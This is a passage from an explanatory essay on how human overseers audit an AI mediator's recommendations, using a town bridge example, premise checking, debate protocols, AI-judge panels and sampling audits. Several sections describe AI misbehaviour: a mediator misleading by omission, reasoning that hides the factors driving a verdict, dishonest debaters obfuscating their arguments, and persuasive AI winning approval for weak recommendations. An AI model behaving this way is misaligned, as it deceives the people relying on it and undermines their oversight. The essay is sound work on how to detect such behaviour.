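The Supreme Court limited this reasoning. An error is not harmless if the defendant disputes the missing point and has evidence that could support a contrary finding. Some defects, such as a biased judge or the complete denial of a lawyer, lead to automatic reversal whatever the evidence because they undermine the whole trial. A mediator could have defects of both kinds. A misquoted traffic count may affect one premise, but if an interested party chose all the evidence the mediator saw, the overseer has no sound part of the report to rely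 on.

Harmless error also applies to agencies. The U.S. Code (2011) requires courts reviewing them to take account of "the rule of prejudicial error", and in *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009) the Supreme Court considered who has to prove the harm. Woodrow Sanders, a veteran, blamed the blindness in his right eye on a wartime explosion. The Department of Veterans Affairs had failed to tell him which evidence it would collect and which he had to provide. He could not say what he would have done differently with proper notice, and the Court ruled against him.

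In a companion case, the department had not told Patricia Simmons what she needed to show that her hearing had worsened. The record left real doubt about whether that mattered, so the Supreme Court sent her case back. In criminal cases the government has to show that an error was harmless, but in ordinary civil and administrative cases the challenger normally has to show harm. The Court justified this partly by arguing that challengers usually know at least as well as anyone how an error hurt them. Three justices dissented, partly because the department has a legal duty to help veterans with their claims.

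*Taking "Due Account" of the APA's Prejudicial Error Rule* finds that courts apply the rule for agencies inconsistently and occasionally make the agency carry the burden.

### Fabricated references

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte had to correct a report it had written for the Australian government about the automated system for penalising welfare recipients. The report cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a large language model to help produce the report. It repaid part of its fee but maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations.

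Deloitte's recommendations could still stand. A claim can be correct even if the work cited for it does not exist, and a recommendation may not depend on the claim at all. In effect, Deloitte was arguing harmless error, meaning that the mistakes did not affect the result. But the usual reason for making the challenger prove harm does not apply here, because a report's writers know far better than its readers which evidence they relied on. An overseer should ask the writers to list the claim that each false reference supported, give real evidence for it, and show which recommendations would change without that claim. Until they do, the overseer has only their word that the recommendations still stand.

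Replacing the false references with real ones is not enough either. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, point out that a real source may not support the claim attached to it. In their example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A "yes" could cite a real rule that sets a 30-day limit, but a neighbouring rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

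The wrong answer would not harm a person who got it on the first day and appealed within the month, but a person who got it on day 45 might give up a valid appeal. Because the same false premise can be harmless for one user and harmful for another, an overseer who knows only one use of a recommendation should be slow to call its errors harmless.

### Matching the standard to the decision

List gives three cases in which the same votes are cast but he thinks the group should treat them differently. In each case, any one of three grounds is enough for the conclusion, and each of three people accepts a different one. Everyone therefore accepts the conclusion, although a majority rejects each ground.

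In the first case, List would go by the conclusion and protect the habitat. In the second, three judges agree that a defendant belongs in prison, but each thinks him guilty of a different crime. List would go by the premises and not imprison him, because a court has to justify a sentence and a wrongful conviction is the worse error. In the third, three judges agree that a trial was unfair, but each points to a different flaw. List would go by the conclusion and order a retrial, since wrongly refusing one would be worse for the defendant. The right standard depends on which mistake is worse and on who is owed a justification, so the structure of the votes cannot settle it.

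The same considerations, together with reuse and cost, suggest the following standards for an overseer:

| Type of decision | Standard | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that people support for different values, such as protecting a habitat | Correct verdict, plus any factual claim that decided someone's support | Agreement on reasons is unnecessary and may be impossible |
| A cheap, reversible choice whose results will soon be visible | Correct verdict | Checking the premises may cost more than a mistake |
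| A precaution, such as delaying a launch or ordering a retrial | Correct verdict | Waiting for agreement on the exact fault could be dangerous or unjust |
| A repair that follows from the precaution | Right reasons | The crew has to know which part is faulty |
| A penalty, or the refusal of a permit or benefit | Right reasons, judged on the grounds given | The person affected needs grounds to contest |
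| A decision whose findings enter a lasting record, such as the bridge | Correct verdict, plus every premise that others will reuse | A false finding can cause a wrong decision later |
| Approval of a mediator for repeated use | Premises that the evidence supports, tested on a sample of cases | Past verdicts may have been lucky |

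## Listing and checking the premises

An overseer who needs more than a correct verdict has to know which premises the mediator relied on, and mediators rarely list them. A typical report is a paragraph of prose in which some claims share a sentence and others are missing altogether. Suppose the report on the bridge reads:

> Inspectors found the bridge deck in fair condition in March, and no lorry over 18 tonnes uses the bridge, so it is safe for present traffic. If the bridge closed, most of its 900 vehicles an hour would move to Mill Lane, which has room for only 400 more. Cutting off the east side would be worse than running a small risk. The bridge should stay open.

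### From a report to a list of premises

The overseer starts by splitting the report into claims that someone could check one at a time, each worded to make sense on its own. Language models are good at this. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) describes a test in which two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers against those answers. All but one claim matched its source, 13 made sense only with the surrounding text, and the model had missed three other claims.

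The overseer then writes out the connection rule, which here is to close the bridge if and only if the deck is unsafe and the detour is adequate. The report also depends on two smaller, unstated rules. The deck is safe if it is sound and no vehicle is too heavy for it, and the detour is inadequate if it lacks room for the vehicles that would move to it. The sentence about cutting off the east side has no role in these rules, because the town has already decided which two things matter. That sentence may be padding, or it may be the real reason for the recommendation.

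The next step is to sort the premises by kind, because the kind determines what the overseer can check. Evidence can settle a factual premise now, such as the result of the March inspection. Nobody can yet confirm a predictive premise, such as where drivers would go if the bridge closed, but the overseer can check its basis, for example what happened in past closures. There is no evidence against which to audit an evaluative premise, such as the claim that isolation is worse than a small risk, so the overseer can check only whether the group really holds that value, which is a factual question.

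To find missing premises, the overseer can assume that every stated claim is true and ask whether the conclusion could still be false. Even if the deck was in fair condition in March and no lorry over 18 tonnes uses it, it could be unsafe if it can bear only 12 tonnes or if something has damaged it since. The report's conclusion therefore also depends on the premises that the deck can bear 18 tonnes and that nothing has damaged it since March.

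Careful readers can overlook missing premises. In *FINEVERIFY*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a test question about an article whose author had supposedly won an architecture medal. Their checking system found no evidence that the writer and the medallist were the same person, and they were in fact two people with the same name.

The overseer must also decide how finely to split the premises. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence reporting that a prime minister announced a stimulus and that unemployment fell, which needs two searches. If the overseer doesn't split the two claims, a checker may find evidence for one and pass both, an error that *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found repeatedly. The first sentence of the bridge report could lead to the same error, because the inspection report would support its first half.

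Splitting claims further doesn't always help. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved results when each part had its own evidence and the judgments on the parts were reliable. When the evidence was coarse or the judgments were unreliable, splitting could leave results unchanged or make them worse. It is sensible to stop once a single piece of evidence could settle each claim.

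Any score based on the share of premises that pass also depends on how the overseer splits the report. If the overseer splits the bridge report into one claim about the deck and one about the detour, half of it is wrong. With the finer list below, only one of seven auditable premises is contradicted. Two mediators' scores are therefore comparable only if the overseer splits both reports the same way, preferably before seeing any results.

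### Checking each premise against sources

With the two unstated premises added, the bridge list has eight entries. The overseer looks for evidence on each premise and marks it "supported" if the evidence confirms it, "contradicted" if the evidence refutes it, and "not found" if the search turns up nothing decisive.

| Premise | Kind | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors found the deck in fair condition in March | Factual | Inspection report | Supported |
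| No lorry over 18 tonnes uses the bridge | Factual | Roadside survey recorded lorries of 26 tonnes | Contradicted |
| The deck can bear 18 tonnes, but not much more (unstated) | Factual | Engineer's load rating | Supported |
| Nothing has damaged the deck since March (unstated) | Factual | River flooded in May; no inspection since | Not found |
| About 900 vehicles an hour use the bridge | Factual | Traffic counter | Supported |
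| Most of them would move to Mill Lane | Predictive | 85% did so during an earlier closure | Supported |
| Mill Lane has room for only 400 more an hour | Factual | Road survey | Supported |
| Isolation is worse than a small risk | Evaluative | None to look for | Referred to the council |

The roadside survey refutes the mediator's finding on the deck, because lorries well above the deck's limit are using it. The finding on the detour is sound. If 85% of the 900 vehicles an hour moved to Mill Lane, that would be 765, almost twice as many as it has room for. An inspection is needed to establish whether flooding has damaged the deck.

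FineVerify, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, automates this kind of check. It chooses among several answers that a model has found to a difficult search question. A model splits the question into requirements that the right answer must meet, searches for evidence on each one and applies the same three labels. FineVerify then picks the answer with the most supported requirements. When Zhao and colleagues counted "not found" as "supported", accuracy on one set of questions fell from 60.5% to 50.5% with GPT-5-mini. An overseer should likewise treat a premise without evidence as unproven and ask the mediator where it came from.

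Human reviewers agreed with 256 of 266 FineVerify labels (96%), but FineVerify's error rate was higher for requirements the evidence did not support. It wrongly passed 5 of the 55 requirements that reviewers judged unsupported (9%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 211 they judged supported (2.4%). Four of the five wrong passes came from Gemini-3-flash, which passed a fifth of the unsupported requirements it judged. These rates are rough because the sample covered only 20 candidate answers.

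Wrong answers also passed 43% of their checks with GPT-5-mini and 81% with Gemini-3-flash, so a high pass rate is weak evidence that a recommendation is right. All the questions had short answers, so the 96% may not hold for longer reports. The auditor of medical discussions described earlier was considerably less accurate on factual claims.

*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) describes a cheaper design used at the recruitment company Indeed. In a single request, a model extracts the claims from a text, judges each against a source document and combines the results. On four of the company's criteria, this was between 0.2 and 10 percentage points more accurate than asking for one overall judgment. On two others, stricter checks lowered measured accuracy, in one case from 95.6% to 82.1%. Qi and colleagues attribute this to outdated labels in the answer keys, and a later review confirmed 67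 of them.

Their system also decides which cases a person should review by checking the model's written reasoning for steps that contradict its conclusion and for quotations that do not appear in the source. On three factual criteria, the system flagged between 17% and 23% of cases, and these contained between 71% and 88% of the errors. An overseer with little staff time could use the same signals to decide which premises to check by hand.

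A person can also contribute knowledge that a search misses. *CO-FACTCHECKER* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which a model writes out its reasoning about a claim and gives the claim a label such as "mostly false". An expert comments in ordinary language, an editing program deletes or rewrites the faulty steps, and the model continues from the corrected text. In an ordinary conversation, the faulty steps remain in the text the model reads and can keep influencing the model.

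The F1 score for the labels rose from 0.17 to 0.28 on one collection of claims and from 0.23 to 0.32 on another. Both scores are still low, even though a model stood in for the expert and had access to the published fact-check. Five people, two of them from fact-checking organisations, then tried the system on 14 claims. They preferred it to a conversation but rated the practical usefulness of working with an AI in this way at only 3.3 out of 5. They reported that the model often treated thin evidence as sufficient and speculated about the rest, which in the bridge table's terms means recording "supported" where it should have recorded "not found".

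### Questioning the mediator

An overseer who could not have produced a long argument may still be able to test it by asking questions. Computer scientists formalize this as an interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who chooses questions that are likely to expose a false claim. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts the idea to a person questioning a language model and allows for mistakes by both.

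The main example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no clashes. The organiser first lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. The organiser then draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a clash, at least one requirement fails. With 100 requirements, each draw therefore has at least a 1% chance of exposing the problem, whatever the model replies.

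Suppose the organiser carries out each check correctly with chance c, and there are J requirements. A schedule with a clash then passes n draws with a chance of at most

(1 − c/J)ⁿ.

If a false claim breaks only one of 100 requirements, an organiser who never makes a mistake needs 299 passed random checks to bring the chance of missing the clash below 5%. An organiser who checks correctly only 90% of the time needs 332. Reading the list from top to bottom is much less work, and this second organiser would find the clash 90% of the time, or 99% after reading it twice. Random checks work better when a false claim breaks many requirements at once. If it broke 20 of the 100, the same organiser would need only 16 checks.

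Asking more questions also makes a sound claim more likely to fail, because the model may cite the wrong record or the organiser may misread the right one. A sound claim that passes each question 99% of the time passes all of 16 questions 85% of the time, but all of 332 only 4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for a number of questions that keeps both kinds of error acceptably low, and for some tasks no such number exists.

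The guarantee applies only to answers that the overseer can check against something other than the mediator. For the bridge, the overseer might ask which survey shows that no lorry over 18 tonnes crosses it, then read the survey. If the overseer only asks the mediator to explain itself, the reply may suggest what to check next, but it does not count as evidence.

Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the method with people. In their simulations, one model questioned another using its own judgment instead of the random draws that the guarantee requires. On 198 hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted without revision 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's false initial answers and 67% of its true ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the false answers and 25% of the true ones, so its approval was no longer evidence that an answer was right. This may be because it lacked the knowledge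 to check the harder claims.

### Narrowing a dispute through debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The judge may not have to understand the whole subject, because the debaters can narrow their dispute to one point. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a change to a computer program that is too long for a person to review:

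- A critic objects that one function returns the wrong value.
- The program's defender traces the function step by step.
- The critic disputes a single step, which uses a library of existing code.
- The defender cites the library's documentation.
- The critic replies that the working system uses a different version.

The judge now only has to look up a version number. A debate about the bridge deck could similarly depend on the weight of the lorries in one survey.

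Debate has modestly improved human judges' accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments about little-known developments in science and technology. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the basic version, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. A single AI adviser arguing for an assigned answer produced no gain.

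With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments, one model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them.

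Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that an overseer could get most of the benefit from one written critique from a capable second model, if someone checks its objections. However, five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debate can fail when an argument is long. Suppose the mediator defends the deck with a load calculation of 60 steps. The deck sags under lorries it should easily bear, so an opposing system has good evidence that the result is wrong, but it cannot tell which step contains the mistake. If there is one mistake, checking five steps at random finds it only 8% of the time. The opponent can say only that there must be an error somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct calculation.

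Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can exploit it by breaking an easy question into parts that are too hard for anyone to judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose naturally in earlier experiments.

Their reply is a different set of rules, called prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims. The estimator gives each one a probability of being true, and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks a probability that it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim alone. If neither side can locate the flaw, the prover can't show that any particular probability is wrong, so the estimator wins. The side making the argument, rather than the critic, now has to point to a specific mistake.

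The drawback is that the protocol also rejects some correct arguments. If the 60 steps are independent and the estimator gives each a 99% chance of being right, the whole calculation has a 55% chance of being right. At 98% per step, the chance falls to 30%. A conclusion that depends on such small differences is unstable, so the protocol rejects it. An argument is stable if its conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its parts shift slightly. For the deck, a load test and two separate inspections might provide a stable argument, since the conclusion could still hold despite some doubt about any of the three.

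Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a false argument, stable or not. The estimator needs only about as much computing power as its opponent. Three of the authors corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version by changing the definition of stability. The proof concerns idealised debaters, so it doesn't show how well real models would play these roles.

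In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can remove the problem by accepting a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. It checks the ten-thousandth step as strictly as the first, so an invalid step cannot go unnoticed in a long proof. It cannot check whether the formal statement means what people think it means, or whether a premise about the world is true. A computer could prove that "keep the bridge open" follows from the town's rule and the premise that the detour is inadequate, but somebody would still have to measure the traffic on Mill Lane to check that premise.

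Simpler automatic checks have the same limit. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, used a program to test equations while a model was still writing out its reasoning, and alerted the model when the two sides did not match. This raised accuracy on mathematics problems by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points in three models. But the program tests each equation on its own, so a valid calculation from a mistaken premise passes. It would accept that 85% of 900 is 765 even if the traffic counter was broken.

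### False alarms

A check on a long list of premises will often produce a flag even when every premise is sound. Suppose a check has a 5% chance of flagging a sound premise, and a recommendation rests on 20 premises, all of them sound. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An overseer who sent back every recommendation with a flag would therefore reject most of the sound ones. Even at the 2.4% rate from the FineVerify review, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 38%.

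Splitting premises more finely makes false alarms more likely. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, checking two sound premises raises at least one false alarm about 10% of the time. If the overseer divides the same two premises into ten claims, the chance rises to about 40%.

A flag is more likely to be correct when more of the premises are wrong. Suppose the check also catches 80% of wrong premises. If one of 20 premises is wrong, the check produces on average 0.8 correct flags and 0.95 false alarms, so fewer than half of its flags are correct. If four are wrong, 80% of its flags are correct.

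The overseer can reduce false alarms by checking each flagged premise a second time and keeping the flag only if both checks agree. If the second check is equally accurate and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among 20 sound premises drops from 64% to 5%, but the share of wrong premises caught also falls from 80% to 64%. Running the same model twice will probably help less because it is likely to repeat its own mistakes, so it is usually better to read the disputed source.

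### Checking a sample

Some recommendations have too many premises to check them all. Suppose one rests on 40 premises, 4 of which are wrong, and the overseer checks 10 at random. The chance of missing all four is

C(36, 10)/C(40, 10) = 0.30,

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The overseer therefore finds at least one wrong premise 70% of the time. The chance varies with the size of the sample and the number of errors:

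| Premises checked, out of 40 | One is wrong | Four are wrong | Eight are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | 43% | 69% |
| 10 | 25% | 70% | 92% |
| 20 | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |

These figures assume that the overseer recognises every wrong premise in the sample. If the overseer recognises only 80% of them, the 70% falls to 60%.

Checking a sample of premises is a good way to detect a report full of errors, but it will often miss a single error. Finding no errors in ten checks is also only weak evidence that the report is sound. If nine of the 40 premises were wrong, a sample of ten would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. Sampling therefore suits an overseer who wants to know how reliable a mediator is across many reports. For a single important decision, an overseer does better to start with the pivotal premises, which are those whose correction would change the verdict.

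The sample must also be random, and the list must be complete before the questions begin. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the organiser writes the list from the schedule in advance, so the model's answers can't change which requirements are on it. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed share of the questions random and using the rest to follow up suspicious answers. If half are random, the overseer needs about twice as many questions to have the same guaranteed chance of exposing an error.

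### True premises that mislead

A report can mislead by leaving something out, even if every premise in it is true. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives the example of a conservative German newspaper's article on a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. The newspaper wrote that only half of respondents considered ARD's political stance balanced, while 22% thought it leaned left. Both figures were accurate, so checking them would not have revealed that the article omitted the 19% who thought ARD was conservative.

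The mediator could do the same with the bridge by reporting that inspectors found no defects in 46 of the deck's 48 beams. If the other two hold up the main span, the deck may be unsafe. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes other forms of selection, such as emphasising a policy's costs while ignoring its benefits, or leaving out background needed to understand an event.

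Fact-checking tools mostly look for false statements. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) calls misleading omission an underexplored problem and studies news previews that are factually correct but give the wrong impression without the full article. A useful test comes from the definition in *RCMN* (2026), which compares the interpretation a message encourages with the one the evidence and context warrant. The overseer could give the mediator's sources to an engineer who has not seen the mediator's report and ask what the engineer concludes about the deck. If the engineer reaches a different conclusion, the overseer should look for what the mediator left out. This works only if the sources are balanced, so the overseer should also search for evidence the mediator never had.

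### Premises that did not drive the verdict

A mediator may state premises that are true and support its verdict, but have reached that verdict for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which a model's written reasoning left out factors that biased its answer, and they recommend checking the claim itself instead of trying to reconstruct the model's thinking.

For a single decision, that is often enough. If the premises are true, nothing important is missing, and the town's rule leads from them to the verdict, the town can rely on the recommendation however the mediator reached it. As with lucky verdicts, how the mediator reached the verdict matters more if the town plans to use it again.

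The overseer can test for this by changing the evidence, as the researchers mentioned earlier did with forecasts. In the bridge case, the overseer could give the mediator a report that the deck is unsafe and a survey showing that Mill Lane has room for 1,000 more vehicles an hour. Under the town's rule, the mediator should then recommend closure. If it accepts both findings but still recommends keeping the bridge open, either it is misapplying the rule or something other than the two premises is influencing it.

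The overseer would have an obvious reason to suspect the sentence about cutting off the east side. To test that suspicion, the overseer could remove the residents' comments about isolation from the altered case and see whether the recommendation changes. Because a model can give different answers to the same question, the overseer should run each version several times and compare how often the model recommends closure.

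## Checking the verdict

An overseer can test whether a recommendation is correct without auditing its premises. This helps when the mediator gives no reasons, when it gives too many to check, or when it may have misapplied the town's rule. The five main methods draw on different evidence:

| Method | What it needs | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derive the verdict again | The evidence, the rule and someone who has not seen the mediator's verdict | A misapplied rule, or a mistake the second person or model does not share | Errors in the evidence they share |
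| Ask a panel of AI judges | Several models that make different mistakes | Mistakes that most of the judges recognise | Mistakes that the judges have in common |
| Put the verdict to the group | Members who are willing to vote | A recommendation the group will not accept | False beliefs that members share |
| Recompute the aggregation | The original votes or opinions and a stated rule | Miscounts and an arbitrary choice of rule | Members' mistakes about the facts |
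| Compare past verdicts with outcomes | A long record of decisions and results | A mediator that is often wrong | Rare failures and options nobody tried |

None of the five will reliably find a wrong premise behind a correct verdict.

### Deriving the verdict again

The most direct check is to have someone else decide the case. The overseer gives the evidence and the connection rule to an engineer, a panel or another AI model, and compares the resulting verdict with the mediator's. The second decision-maker should not see the mediator's verdict first, because it could influence theirs.

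Suppose that each of the 100 towns in the earlier calculation consults a second mediator. It also judges each premise with an accuracy of 0.8, and its mistakes are independent of the first mediator's. On average, the comparison would give these results:

| First mediator's report | Towns | Second mediator agrees | Second mediator disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict, both premises right | 64 | 52 | 12 |
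| Correct verdict, a premise wrong | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| Wrong verdict | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 27 |

The second opinion flags 13 of the 18 wrong verdicts. When the mediators agree, their verdict is correct 94% of the time, compared with 82% for one mediator alone. But the first mediator was right in about half of the 27 disagreements, so a disagreement is a reason to investigate the verdict rather than reverse it. The check also passes 16 of the 18 correct verdicts that rest on a wrong premise.

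These figures would be worse if the two mediators tended to make the same mistakes, as two copies of one model or two readers of the same faulty inspection report might. Sending an engineer to the bridge costs more but provides new evidence.

Asking a model whether an answer is right is easier than having it solve the problem again, but it can be a much weaker check. In *ReFlect*, Huang (2026) tested nine ways of checking answers from two older, mid-sized models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The 300 problems covered software repair, questions about scientific papers, logical deduction, competition mathematics, household planning and company finances. Huang reports that the checkers accepted 76% to 98% of wrong answers. A separate model that saw only the problem and the proposed answer did no better, so models overlooking their own mistakes does not fully explain the failures.

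Huang counted any answer without full marks as wrong, so some of the accepted answers were partly right. Current models are far more capable than the two he tested. Still, the only change that helped much was to stop relying on a model's opinion. When ordinary code worked out the answers to the mathematics and finance problems, the average score across all six kinds of task was 28.0%, compared with 18.7% for the best comparable version without it. In the bridge case, a few lines of code could apply the town's rule to the mediator's findings and catch every misapplication.

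### Asking a panel of AI judges

AI judges often make the same mistakes, so consulting several instead of one may help less than the Condorcet jury theorem implies. The theorem assumes that the judges' errors are independent.

Statisticians measure the loss with an effective number of votes. Averaging n independent judgments divides the variance of their error by n. If the errors of each pair of judges have a correlation of r, averaging divides the variance only by

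n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The result is the number of independent judges that would be as informative as the panel. It equals the panel size n if the correlation r is 0, and 1 if r is 1. As the panel grows, the result approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.4 no panel is more informative than 2.5 independent judges.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes.

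The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. On three further sets of questions, the panel was worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes and scored 2.5 to 6.5 points below its best member.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The panel was wrong on 37% of the other pairs, so an overseer can still use unanimity to decide which answers to check first. Having the judges reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors and reduced the panel's worth to 1.94 votes.

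The sentence pairs were often ambiguous, and some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would provide between four and six. The comparison favours people somewhat, because people also supplied the answer key, but it suggests that a few human reviewers may add more to an AI panel than several extra models.

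Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between judges in Kohli's panel. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. The most similar pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. A panel with only the best judge from each family was worth 1.93 votes, less than the full panel of nine was worth.

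A second family can be more useful for deciding which answers need a closer look. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question, then measured how improbable a second model found that answer. The method's score is the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On general-knowledge exam questions it averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. In one pairing of equally large models from different families, the method scored 0.90 and the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.50.

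The second model did not have to be stronger than the first on those questions. The advantage was smaller in mathematics, and when the question came with a text containing the answer, the first model's own uncertainty was sometimes the better guide. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

A mixed panel can also beat its best member if it gives more weight to reliable judges. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) combined nine small models, chosen so that their errors would differ. Their method works without an answer key. It estimates the right answers, scores each model against those estimates, gives the higher-scoring models more weight, and repeats until the scores settle. On 1,560 questions the panel scored 76.9%, 2.0 points above the best single model and about 14 above a plain majority vote. Much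 of the gain over a plain vote came from using the full spread of each model's answers instead of only its first choice.

This method assumes that the models err independently. If most of them share a mistake, the method will treat their agreement as a sign of reliability. A similar method closed no more than 11% of the gap between Kohli's panel and an independent one. An overseer should therefore test a panel on questions with known answers, calculate r and compare the panel with its best member. Kohli advises caution if the effective number of votes is less than half the number of judges.

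### Putting the verdict to the group

The overseer can also ask the group to ratify the recommendation before anyone acts on it. A vote can show that the mediator misunderstood the members or ignored an objection that matters to them. It also gives the decision a legitimacy that an outside judge can't provide.

However, approval measures acceptance, and a group may reject a recommendation for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. If the mediator used the premise-based procedure for the seven-member council described earlier, it would recommend closing the bridge, and the council would reject the recommendation by five votes to two. The council would be correct to reject closure, because the detour is inadequate. But two of the five members voting against closure mistakenly believe both that the deck is safe and that the detour is adequate.

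A ratification vote is harder to interpret when the mediator has argued for its own recommendation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A town's ratification vote is a different setting, but a mediator that persuasive could probably win approval for a weak recommendation.

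In a large group, the overseer can measure how much the mediator's argument affects approval. A random half of the members would see only the recommendation, and the other half would also see the argument for it. Suppose 50% of the first half and 70% of the second approve. With 200 people in each half, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the argument almost certainly had an effect. Members may have learned something true from it or may simply have found it well written, and the overseer would have to check its claims to find out which.

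### Recomputing the aggregation

When a recommendation is supposed to follow from a group's votes or preferences, the overseer can repeat the calculation. The overseer needs the original inputs and a rule that the group chose in advance. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, reports an audit from August 2026 of what three models do without such a rule. In one case, two people had rated five options from 0 to 10:

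| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower of the two ratings | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Maximising the total rating leads to C, while protecting the less satisfied person leads to D, whose lower rating is higher than that of any other option. When Du let the models choose a reasonable way to combine the preferences, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, while Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D.

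Du tested the models on 1,200 sets of ratings for which the two rules disagreed. Half of the sets were random and half came from a film-rating site. When the request did not mention a rule, each model made a recommendation at least 93% of the time without first asking how to combine the preferences. On the random ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the option with the highest total in 95.5% of its recommendations, Qwen in 59.2% and Claude in 43.9%. On the film ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol's figure fell to 55.6%. Repeating a request changed the recommendation in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model.

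Yet the models picked the correct option in all 1,500 trials in which Du stated the rule. When users kept the choice of rule for themselves, the models almost always listed the alternatives and asked which rule to apply. The models could do the arithmetic, so the differences between their recommendations came from leaving the rule unspecified.

An overseer should therefore have the group settle on the rule first, then recompute the result with an ordinary program. Du's cases had only two people, five options and explicit numbers. A mediator that works from written opinions must first turn them into votes or rankings, and repeating the final calculation does not test that step. With the Habermas Machine, for example, an overseer could rerun the simulated election and confirm its winner even if the predicted rankings were wrong.

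### Confirming a winner from a sample

Suppose the mediator reads 10,000 written comments and reports that 60% of residents oppose closing the bridge. The overseer can't reread them all, but can check the report without doing so. Election officials in several American states have a similar problem and use risk-limiting audits, which the statistician Philip Stark developed. Auditors examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never get it, they count every ballot by hand.

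The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will leave a wrong winner in place. In one common version, the auditors start with a score of 1. If the reported result is 60% to 40%, they multiply the score by 1.2 (0.6/0.5) for each sampled ballot that supports the reported winner and by 0.8 (0.4/0.5) for each one that supports the loser. For a risk limit of 5%, they stop when the score reaches 20 (1/0.05).

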